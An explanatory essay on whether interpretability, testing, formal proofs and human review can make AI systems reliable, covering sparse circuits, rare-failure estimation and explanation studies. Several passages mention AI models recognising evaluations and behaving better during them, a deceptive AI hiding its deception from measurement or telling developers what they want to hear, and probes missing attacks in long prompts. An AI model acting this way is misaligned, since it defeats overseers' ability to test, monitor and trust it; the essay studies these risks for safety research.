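In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited how many connections a model could have, so that each neuron had little room to mix unrelated things. They didn't choose any concepts in advance.

After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The models were small and trained only on Python code. The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each one. To test a circuit, they froze everything else at its average value and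 checked that the model could still do the task. They also removed only the circuit and checked that performance collapsed.

At equal loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. The one for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. (Cammarata's claim that ordinary networks are already legible concerns neurons, not weights.)

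For a given model size, fewer connections mean worse predictions. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability. Modern chips are designed to multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and they gain little when scattered weights are zero. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones.

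They used one circuit to predict a failure. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the same nested list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. The real model failed on long lists in this way, much as the Gemini probes that averaged their scores missed attacks in long prompts.

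Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading the circuit made it possible to predict the failure, even in models that nobody could read, but the readable model still made the mistake.

### Whether readable models are more reliable

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained networks to predict the emotions that listeners hear in film soundtracks. The interpretable network first estimated seven musical qualities, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and used those to predict the emotions. A second network had the same structure but wasn't trained on the seven qualities, so its middle layer had no particular meaning. They then tested the networks with tiny adversarial changes to the audio.

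The readable network was substantially more robust to attacks than the opaque ones. It did about as well as networks trained specifically to resist them, and took less computing to train. However, it had also learned from ratings of 5,000 music clips, while the opaque networks learned from only 360 clips. The extra data might explain the advantage. A fairer control would be a network that learns the same ratings as a side task but doesn't use them to predict emotions.

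It is still unclear whether language models built to be interpretable are more predictable and reliable. Madsen and colleagues report no tests of repeated runs, paraphrases or calibration, and Gao and colleagues measured the size and accuracy of circuits. Building a model to be interpretable is unlikely to make its outputs more consistent, because rounding errors and random word choices would remain. It seems more likely to make the model more robust, if training on concepts discourages it from relying on accidental details.

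A proper comparison would use models that differ only in the constraint. The small models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept module come close. The models should have equal accuracy, because the consistency formula allows more variation when accuracy is near 50%. Researchers would train several copies of each, since Li and colleagues' bracket models were all perfect on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones. Each copy would answer the same questions several times, then answer paraphrased versions and questions from a field missing from its training data. Researchers would compare outcome consistency, the share of accuracy each model keeps after each change, and the Brier score.

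The test should also include an ordinary model trained directly for reliability. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained safety filters to give paraphrases of the same text similar scores. This made the filters more consistent and reduced their calibration error by up to 40%, without anyone examining their internals. If an interpretable model did no better than a model trained this way, a company that only wanted consistent answers would have little reason to pay for interpretability.

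## Rare failures and the limits of assurance

Comparing two models on a few thousand questions can show which one fails less often, but not that either of them almost never fails. For a system that makes payments or controls machinery, people need evidence that failures are that rare, and getting it through testing takes a very large number of tests.

### What a clean test record can support

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate $p$, and $n$ independent tests produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

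$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If each test of an agent lasted an hour, that would be about 340 years of running time, though a company could run many copies at once. One failure among the three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

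A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

The bound also assumes that the tests come from the same conditions as real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real requests is of a kind missing from the tests, and the system fails on a tenth of those. Users will see 100 failures per million requests, however many tests the system has passed. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, also breaks the assumption.

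Rewording a harmful request can greatly change a model's chance of answering it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated this chance for several models, then had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance for the worst paraphrase.

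Understanding a system could in principle give more assurance than testing it, because an explanation can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, we can trust column addition without testing every pair of numbers, because it handles one column at a time and each column has only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). Checking those cases, together with a short argument about carrying, shows that the procedure works for numbers of any length.

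### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to do the same for neural networks. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, so they could compare the performance each proof guaranteed with the model's actual performance.

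They first worked out how the networks do the task. Each network has a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies whatever it attends to. With the inputs 10, 12, 19 and 20, about 77% of the weight goes to 20, so the network outputs 20.

A compact proof consists of a calculation $C$ and a mathematical argument. The calculation turns a network's weights $\theta$ into a number, and the argument shows that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy $s$:

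$$C(\theta) \le s(\theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Running the calculation on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Most of the proof's length is the arithmetic in $C$, and a better explanation of the network can reduce it. For example, attention produces a weighted average of what it copies, and an average can't be worse than the worst thing in it, so it is enough to check simplified inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network gets the relevant simplified inputs right, it must also get the original input right.

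| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound the network's parts separately | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, but account for what the parts have in common | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The last two rows show how understanding can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. A proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input number. When that number is small the parts are 5 and 1, and when it is large they are 1 and 5, so the lead is always 6. A proof that treats the parts separately has to assume that both are 1, so it can guarantee a lead of only 2. If some unexplained part of the network could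 reduce the lead by 3, that proof could no longer guarantee a right answer, but a proof that uses the connection between the parts could still guarantee a lead of 3.

The guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Some of the proofs simplify the attention calculation to a single direction that runs from small numbers to large ones. At the same length, these proofs gave better guarantees for networks in which the simplification was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a vague or mistaken explanation will not produce a good guarantee.

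As a certificate of reliability, however, even the 95.3% bound is poor. It leaves room for failures on nearly 5% of inputs, while the real networks failed on about 0.08%. The problem gets worse with more layers, because a proof has to assume that small unexplained errors combine in the most damaging way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for this growth. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K$ is the most that a layer can magnify an existing error, and $\delta$ is the new error it adds, then

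$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the possible error after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error from a single layer. The real errors may mostly cancel, but proving that the total error is smaller requires explaining why they cancel.

That work also made progress towards proofs that researchers don't have to devise by hand for each new network and task. It shows how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe all of a model's layers. The method gave no useful bound for a whole 33-million-parameter story-writing model, though it did for individual layers of one type. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder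 about 20% less accurate at reconstructing activations. Commercial models have thousands of times as many parameters, so compact proofs are still a long way from covering them.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

An estimate of the failure rate gives weaker assurance than a proof, but it is easier to get. Ordinary sampling is almost useless when the expected number of failures in the sample is far below one, because it nearly always finds none. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a result can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

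Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make a transformer output a particular token, using models with one, two and four layers. They first measured token probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

One of their methods extrapolates from the activations. It splits each input's activations into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. Suppose an output occurs only when both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 samples, each unusual value appears about ten times, but the two will probably never appear together. Pairing the parts from the 10,000 samples gives 100 million combinations, about 100 of which have both unusual values, so the estimated probability of the output is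 one in a million. This estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent.

The other main approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for having searched. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. But Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate it.

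Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of activations pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and so on, six steps reach a one-in-a-million event. The method generates new activations at each step instead of searching for text. It was usually more accurate than extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. A safety auditor might still prefer extrapolation, because its mistakes are mostly overestimates of risk. These tests used the same small models as the 2024 tests.

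In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated networks' average output without using any samples. They started with a mathematical description of the inputs and used the weights to calculate how each layer would change the values' averages, spread and relationships to one another. For networks with four hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. The method also estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that amount of sampling could measure, with a typical error below 30%. However, these networks had random weights, and training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. The researchers leave trained networks as an open problem.

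Angell and colleagues got much closer to real products, with models up to Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They steered a copy of each model towards harmful answers, sampled from the copy and corrected for the steering:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the steered copy would write answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's rate is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the copy would contain about 200 harmful answers to average over, but a thousand from the original would probably contain none.

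This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Phi-4 gave harmful answers to only 1.0% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 27.1% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. The researchers also judged the method against those 10,000 samples, so nobody has directly checked estimates as low as 1 in 8 million.

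A steered copy can also miss some of the original's kinds of failure. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind the copy almost never writes, most runs will estimate the rate of harmful answers at about half its true value, with no sign that anything is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make estimates collapse even when the copy fails often.

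Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through many answers, copies the promising ones and drops some of the rest, then adjusts the weight of each answer so that the estimate stays correct on average. Early on, it groups the answers by the model's activations, since a few words of text rarely show where an answer is heading. In one story-writing test with a 33-million-parameter model, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that scored only the text was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, so the activations helped. Single runs were still unreliable, because the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000 when the true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000.

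The method was also more accurate than steering on Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of harmful request, with true failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. White-box methods have therefore reduced the computation needed to estimate rare failure rates on given prompts in models of up to about 14 billion parameters, but these estimates do not predict which prompts people will send.

### Nanda's argument against high reliability

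In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor black-box methods will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without a major breakthrough. He tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He used to believe, as many people hope, that interpretability would eventually provide the assurance that testing can't. The argument for this view is that a deceptive AI could say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder.

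Nanda argues in part that explanations are incomplete. Sparse autoencoders have errors and miss features, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. He guesses that an ability such as deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. Researchers also have no complete account of any large model to check their explanations against, so they can't easily measure how much they have missed.

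Nanda thinks interpretability is more promising for showing that a model is misaligned than for showing that it isn't. Planting flaws in a model can show how often auditors miss flaws of that kind, but not whether the model has other kinds. Nanda asks whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. More generally, he thinks people can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

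Compact proofs support his point about incomplete explanations, because a small unexplained remainder ruined the guarantee. But they also show that researchers can prove a failure is absent when the network is small and the failure can be defined exactly.

One reader replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another agreed in principle but said that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied. Nanda disagreed with the first reader, at least given what researchers currently count as understanding, because features might carry more information than their labels suggest. Steerling's "sports" concept, for example, also carried information about gender. Nanda said he might agree under a stricter definition, but he still worried that parts that make sense individually could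 do something unexpected together. He mainly doubted whether anyone could reach that level of understanding in practice.

Another reply was that if each generation of AI helps to align the next, developers might only need to know whether deception is becoming more or less common, rather than prove that it is absent. This would be much easier to measure, although a model that had learned to hide deception from the measurement would make the trend look better than it was.

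Some readers thought black-box methods deserved less confidence too. Nanda considers reading a model's chain of thought one of the more promising options, but future models might reason in a form that people can't read. Nanda also left open the possibility of large numbers of AI researchers finding methods nobody can foresee.

He concludes that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. Probes could serve as a first layer that takes little compute, as they already do in Anthropic's misuse filters. Interpretability could also make behavioural tests more realistic and suggest explanations for strange incidents. A weak method is still worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the others. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1%, though safeguards that tend to miss the same actions would together miss more.

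By the $3/n$ rule, a developer who wanted to demonstrate the 0.1% figure would need to test the safeguards on about 3,000 realistic dangerous actions, and the safeguards would have to catch every one. Nanda's position is therefore sensible for today's systems, where catching more failures is valuable even if nobody can certify how many remain.

### Checking the output instead of the model

For some tasks, people can be confident in an answer without trusting the model that produced it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Gross and Agrawal, who worked on compact proofs, are among its authors.

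The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into exact mathematical statements and proved them. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A separate program, Rocq, checks every step, so nobody has to read them. If Claude writes a faulty proof, Rocq rejects it and Claude tries again, so an unreliable model takes longer but doesn't weaken the result.

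A proof covers every input within its limits, including ones that testers would almost never try. According to the Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (РБК-Украина), the project found a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the fixed versions correct.

The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The programs could still produce a wrong result, and the proofs don't cover multithreaded programs.

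Someone also has to state what the program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal arguments that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers gave it the rule the code was supposed to obey, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

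Mathematics is well suited to this approach because the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal Anthropic model wrote a 13-million-line proof in 11 days for the proof checker Lean. To rely on the proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the short statement at the top is Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean checks the rest.

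This route works when people can define a correct answer exactly and a program can check it before anyone acts on it. Examples include proofs, many properties of software, and timetables that must avoid clashes. No formal rule captures everything that would make a biography, a medical opinion or a hiring decision wrong. The same difficulty limits proofs about language models. Claude could perhaps write longer compact proofs than people can, but someone would still have to define a harmful answer and describe the requests that users will send.

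Many practical tasks can use a partial check. An airline could let an agent propose refunds, then have ordinary software confirm the booking, the amount and the refund period before any money moves. If that software is correct, no refund will break the rules it checks, however erratic the agent is. The software won't stop the agent from misunderstanding a complaint, or from telling a bereaved customer about a discount that doesn't exist.

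## Whether people decide better when they can see how a model works

When no program can check a model's answer, a person often decides whether to accept it. For example, a radiologist may review scans that a model flags, or an airline employee may approve refunds that an agent proposes. The system's reliability then depends partly on that person's judgement. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes the usual hope that an interpretable model will behave as its users expect, so that people and model perform better together. Experiments have often failed to find this benefit.

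### A readable model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments in New York City had sold for, with help from a model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions. The groups with a model differed only in whether it used two features or eight, and whether they saw its formula or just its output. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

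The two-feature formula was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The formula predicts a price of $1,015,000 for a one-bathroom, 925-square-foot apartment that sold for $925,000. But it ignores bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million. The researchers invented that second apartment to see who would notice the mistake.

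The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations. (This and the other effect sizes for these experiments are rough conversions from the published test statistics.) However, they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following the model would have helped on typical apartments, where it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

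People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment. They stayed about 0.2 standard deviations closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the output. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result, with a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Participants had just written down what they thought the model would predict, and those who understood the formula had written down a high number. In the third experiment, 1,000 people instead recorded their own estimates before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people were not asked to guess the model's prediction, yet the gap returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.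 When a message warned people about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the gap vanished for this apartment and became too small to distinguish from chance for an even stranger one. The researchers think the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

Having a model mattered more than seeing how it worked. People with a model did about 1.1 standard deviations better than people without one on typical apartments, but about 0.6 standard deviations worse on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000.

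The formula did help the researchers, who saw from it that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. An auditor with time to look for a model's weaknesses can use a formula in a way that someone pricing a dozen apartments apparently can't. The experiments covered only laypeople and one simple kind of model, but they are a good reason to test whether a readable model helps its users rather than assume it does.

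### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation is usually more text from the same model, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. The researchers had ChatGPT write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers.

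Justified reliance means following a right answer, and over-reliance means following a wrong one. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy across cases where Theta was right and cases where it was wrong.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
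| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Sources helped even though only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on one. When answers came with neither explanations nor sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

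How much such an explanation helps depends on how often the model is right. It raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong, so it would help on average with any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 63% to 72%, but they would score 90% by accepting every answer. The explanations also made people worse at catching wrong answers, which is the main reason to have a reviewer.

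People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, which would make its wrong answers harder to spot.

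*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people on two tasks: predicting whether a student had passed a course and whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The type of explanation accounted for only about 0.9% of the variation in accuracy (a partial eta squared of 0.009), indistinguishable from no effect, and about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the model. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

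Neither study included people working without any AI. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment that did, using logic questions from the American law school admission test. People's accuracy improved by 10% with a language model's help but was still 4% below the model's own. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which older kinds of explanation, such as lists of important features, often improved decisions no more than showing the prediction alone. One exception was a 2024 experiment at an art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

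### Showing confidence instead

A confidence score is shorter than an explanation and shows a reviewer more directly which answers to check. In a 2024 experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people decided better when they saw a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction than when they saw only the prediction. But *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews evidence that marking uncertain words in a language model's answer, while it reduces over-reliance, often slows people down and doesn't reliably help them judge when to rely on the model. It also cites earlier work in which explanations helped people judge how far to trust a model mainly when they also saw its confidence.

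*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested about 200 people, comparing an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their decisions. The AI's level of certainty did have an effect (partial eta squared of 0.12), but the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are about confidence, which can rise without people making better decisions.

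People also weigh the AI's answer against their own confidence. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, and 36% of the time when they were most sure. This is sensible only if people tend to be right when they feel sure.

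None of these experiments compared explanations, confidence scores and no AI on the same task with similar groups of people, so we can't rank the three from their results. But they suggest that interpretability could help users without showing them a model's internals, because probes can sometimes provide better calibrated confidence scores.

### Data scientists with interpretability tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). The participants used two common tools to look for typical problems in data and models. One was a generalised additive model, which plots the effect of each input separately and adds the effects up. The other was SHAP, which divides any model's prediction among the model's inputs. Even these experts tended to trust the tools too much, according to a summary that Jude (2020) wrote for a university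 course.

In the audits described earlier, an auditor could over-rely on a plausible feature label, just as a customer can over-rely on a plausible paragraph. Unlike most users, though, the auditors at Anthropic could guard against this by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changed. The study is also fairly weak evidence about auditors, because its tools explain predictions from tables of data and much of its evidence comes from a survey.

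### Whether a tested record can replace understanding

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, perhaps people should rely on evidence that a system works, without needing to know how. In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine has long done this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood is still unclear.

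Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would harm patients. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fair or justified decisions, and can often achieve those ends in other ways.

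In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give a more general argument about computer simulations. A simulation takes far more steps than anybody could check, but they argue that people are still justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, whereas a good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck.

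On their account, users also need reasons to think that the process is reliable, and these can come from four sources. First, engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Second, they can compare it with other models. For example, two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy gave closely matching times for its peak, though their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5% to 10%. The third source is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is the judgement of experts.

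*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this account to machine learning, where some of the support is weaker. Engineers can compare a simulation with the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has written equations for what a neural network should have learned. Engineers can still compare the network's outputs with the facts.

The main objection is that a record covers only conditions like those it came from. Durán and Formanek largely accept this. They claim only that a reliable process will very likely be reliable in similar situations, and they warn against moving a successful method from one field to a completely different one. London likewise wants regulators to restrict each medical model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate.

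The disagreement is therefore about how people can tell whether a new situation is similar enough to earlier ones. If the espresso machine moves to another building, someone who knows that it depends on the water pressure will check the pressure and ignore the colour of the walls. Someone who has only the machine's record would have to make more coffee to find out which differences matter.

In a well-known medical case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it. London replies that the network was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care.

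That is true, but a hospital that used the network this way would change the conditions that produced its record. London proposes comparing a tool with ordinary care in a trial before adopting it. A trial could reveal the problem, though perhaps only after some patients had been harmed, while a doctor reading the simpler model could spot it beforehand.

Other ethicists reply to London that a less accurate but interpretable model could still be better for patients if doctors made better use of it. The experiments above give little reason to assume that doctors would, although most of the participants were not doctors. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it undermines either their performance in new settings or clinicians' decisions when using them. A hospital can test for both problems.

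### A diagnostic tool and a general-purpose agent

London's argument works well for a fixed diagnostic tool, such as a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The task stays the same, the model doesn't change between updates, and doctors can eventually find out whether each diagnosis was right. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies Durán and Formanek's account to medical AI and concludes that reliability can justify trust without transparency. Krishnan's argument also applies, because a hospital can check for unfairness by comparing error rates between groups of patients. A new camera or a different population could make the tool's past results misleading, but a hospital can test it on a few hundred of its own photographs and repeat the test whenever something changes. Understanding the model would help mainly by showing which changes require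 a new test.

All these arguments are weaker for a general-purpose agent. If 20 circumstances of a task can each vary in two ways, there are more than a million combinations, and 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them. The agent may handle many of the rest well, but we can't tell which from its record. Developers also keep changing its model, instructions and tools, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. London's comparison with aspirin doesn't hold for such an agent, because a drug has a fixed composition and doctors test it for particular uses.

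Understanding how a model works would therefore be most valuable for agents, and some evidence from much simpler tasks suggests that knowing a mechanism helps people predict errors after conditions change. But nobody can explain a whole agent well enough for the explanation to replace its track record. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term to judge the risks of a particular deployment. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

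For now, a company can give an agent narrow, repeated jobs for which its track record is informative, and have a person approve unusual actions. The apartment experiments suggest asking that person for a judgement before showing them the agent's proposal, and flagging anything unusual about the case. The experiment with Theta suggests showing sources the person can check, and being cautious about adding the agent's own argument for its proposal.

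## Whether alignment research makes products behave more consistently

A person who approves an agent's actions would have fewer unwanted actions to catch if the agent did what people wanted more often. Alignment research aims for this, although much of it concerns future AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Some researchers expect the same work to make today's products more dependable, because misaligned models and unreliable products both do things people didn't intend.

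### An argument about self-driving cars

In 2022, Casper argued in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* that work on existential safety overlaps with work on near-term applications. He was replying to Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, who had warned that people might come to associate alignment with making chatbots inoffensive. Casper's examples included self-driving cars. To make them safe, engineers would have to make the systems more robust and better at detecting unusual situations, and he expected those techniques to be useful later, when the stakes were higher.

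In the comments, Casper was surprised that a tool for detecting anomalies in a superintelligence might be no use for a car. Christiano answered that ARC had two special problems in mind. An AI might think about the world so differently from people that it answers questions by predicting what a person would say, whether or not that is true. Or it might recognise an evaluation and behave differently once it believes the evaluation is over. Christiano doubted that either problem explains why cars crash. He thought anyone who wanted fewer crashes should find out which failures matter most and work on those, so it was a mistake to judge ARC's research by its effect on present reliability. He made a partial exception for adversarial testing and training.

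Casper replied that "any misaligned model will have a bug", meaning some set of inputs on which it behaves badly, and that he struggled to think of a tool that would find only the dangerous bugs. A third commenter suggested a detector of untruthfulness, which wouldn't flag a car that drives badly, because the car isn't choosing to drive badly and can't drive any better. Casper answered that the detector used a general probing technique, which engineers could apply to other properties. The commenter thought this depended on whether further research improved the technique in general or only for truthfulness, and Casper accepted the distinction.

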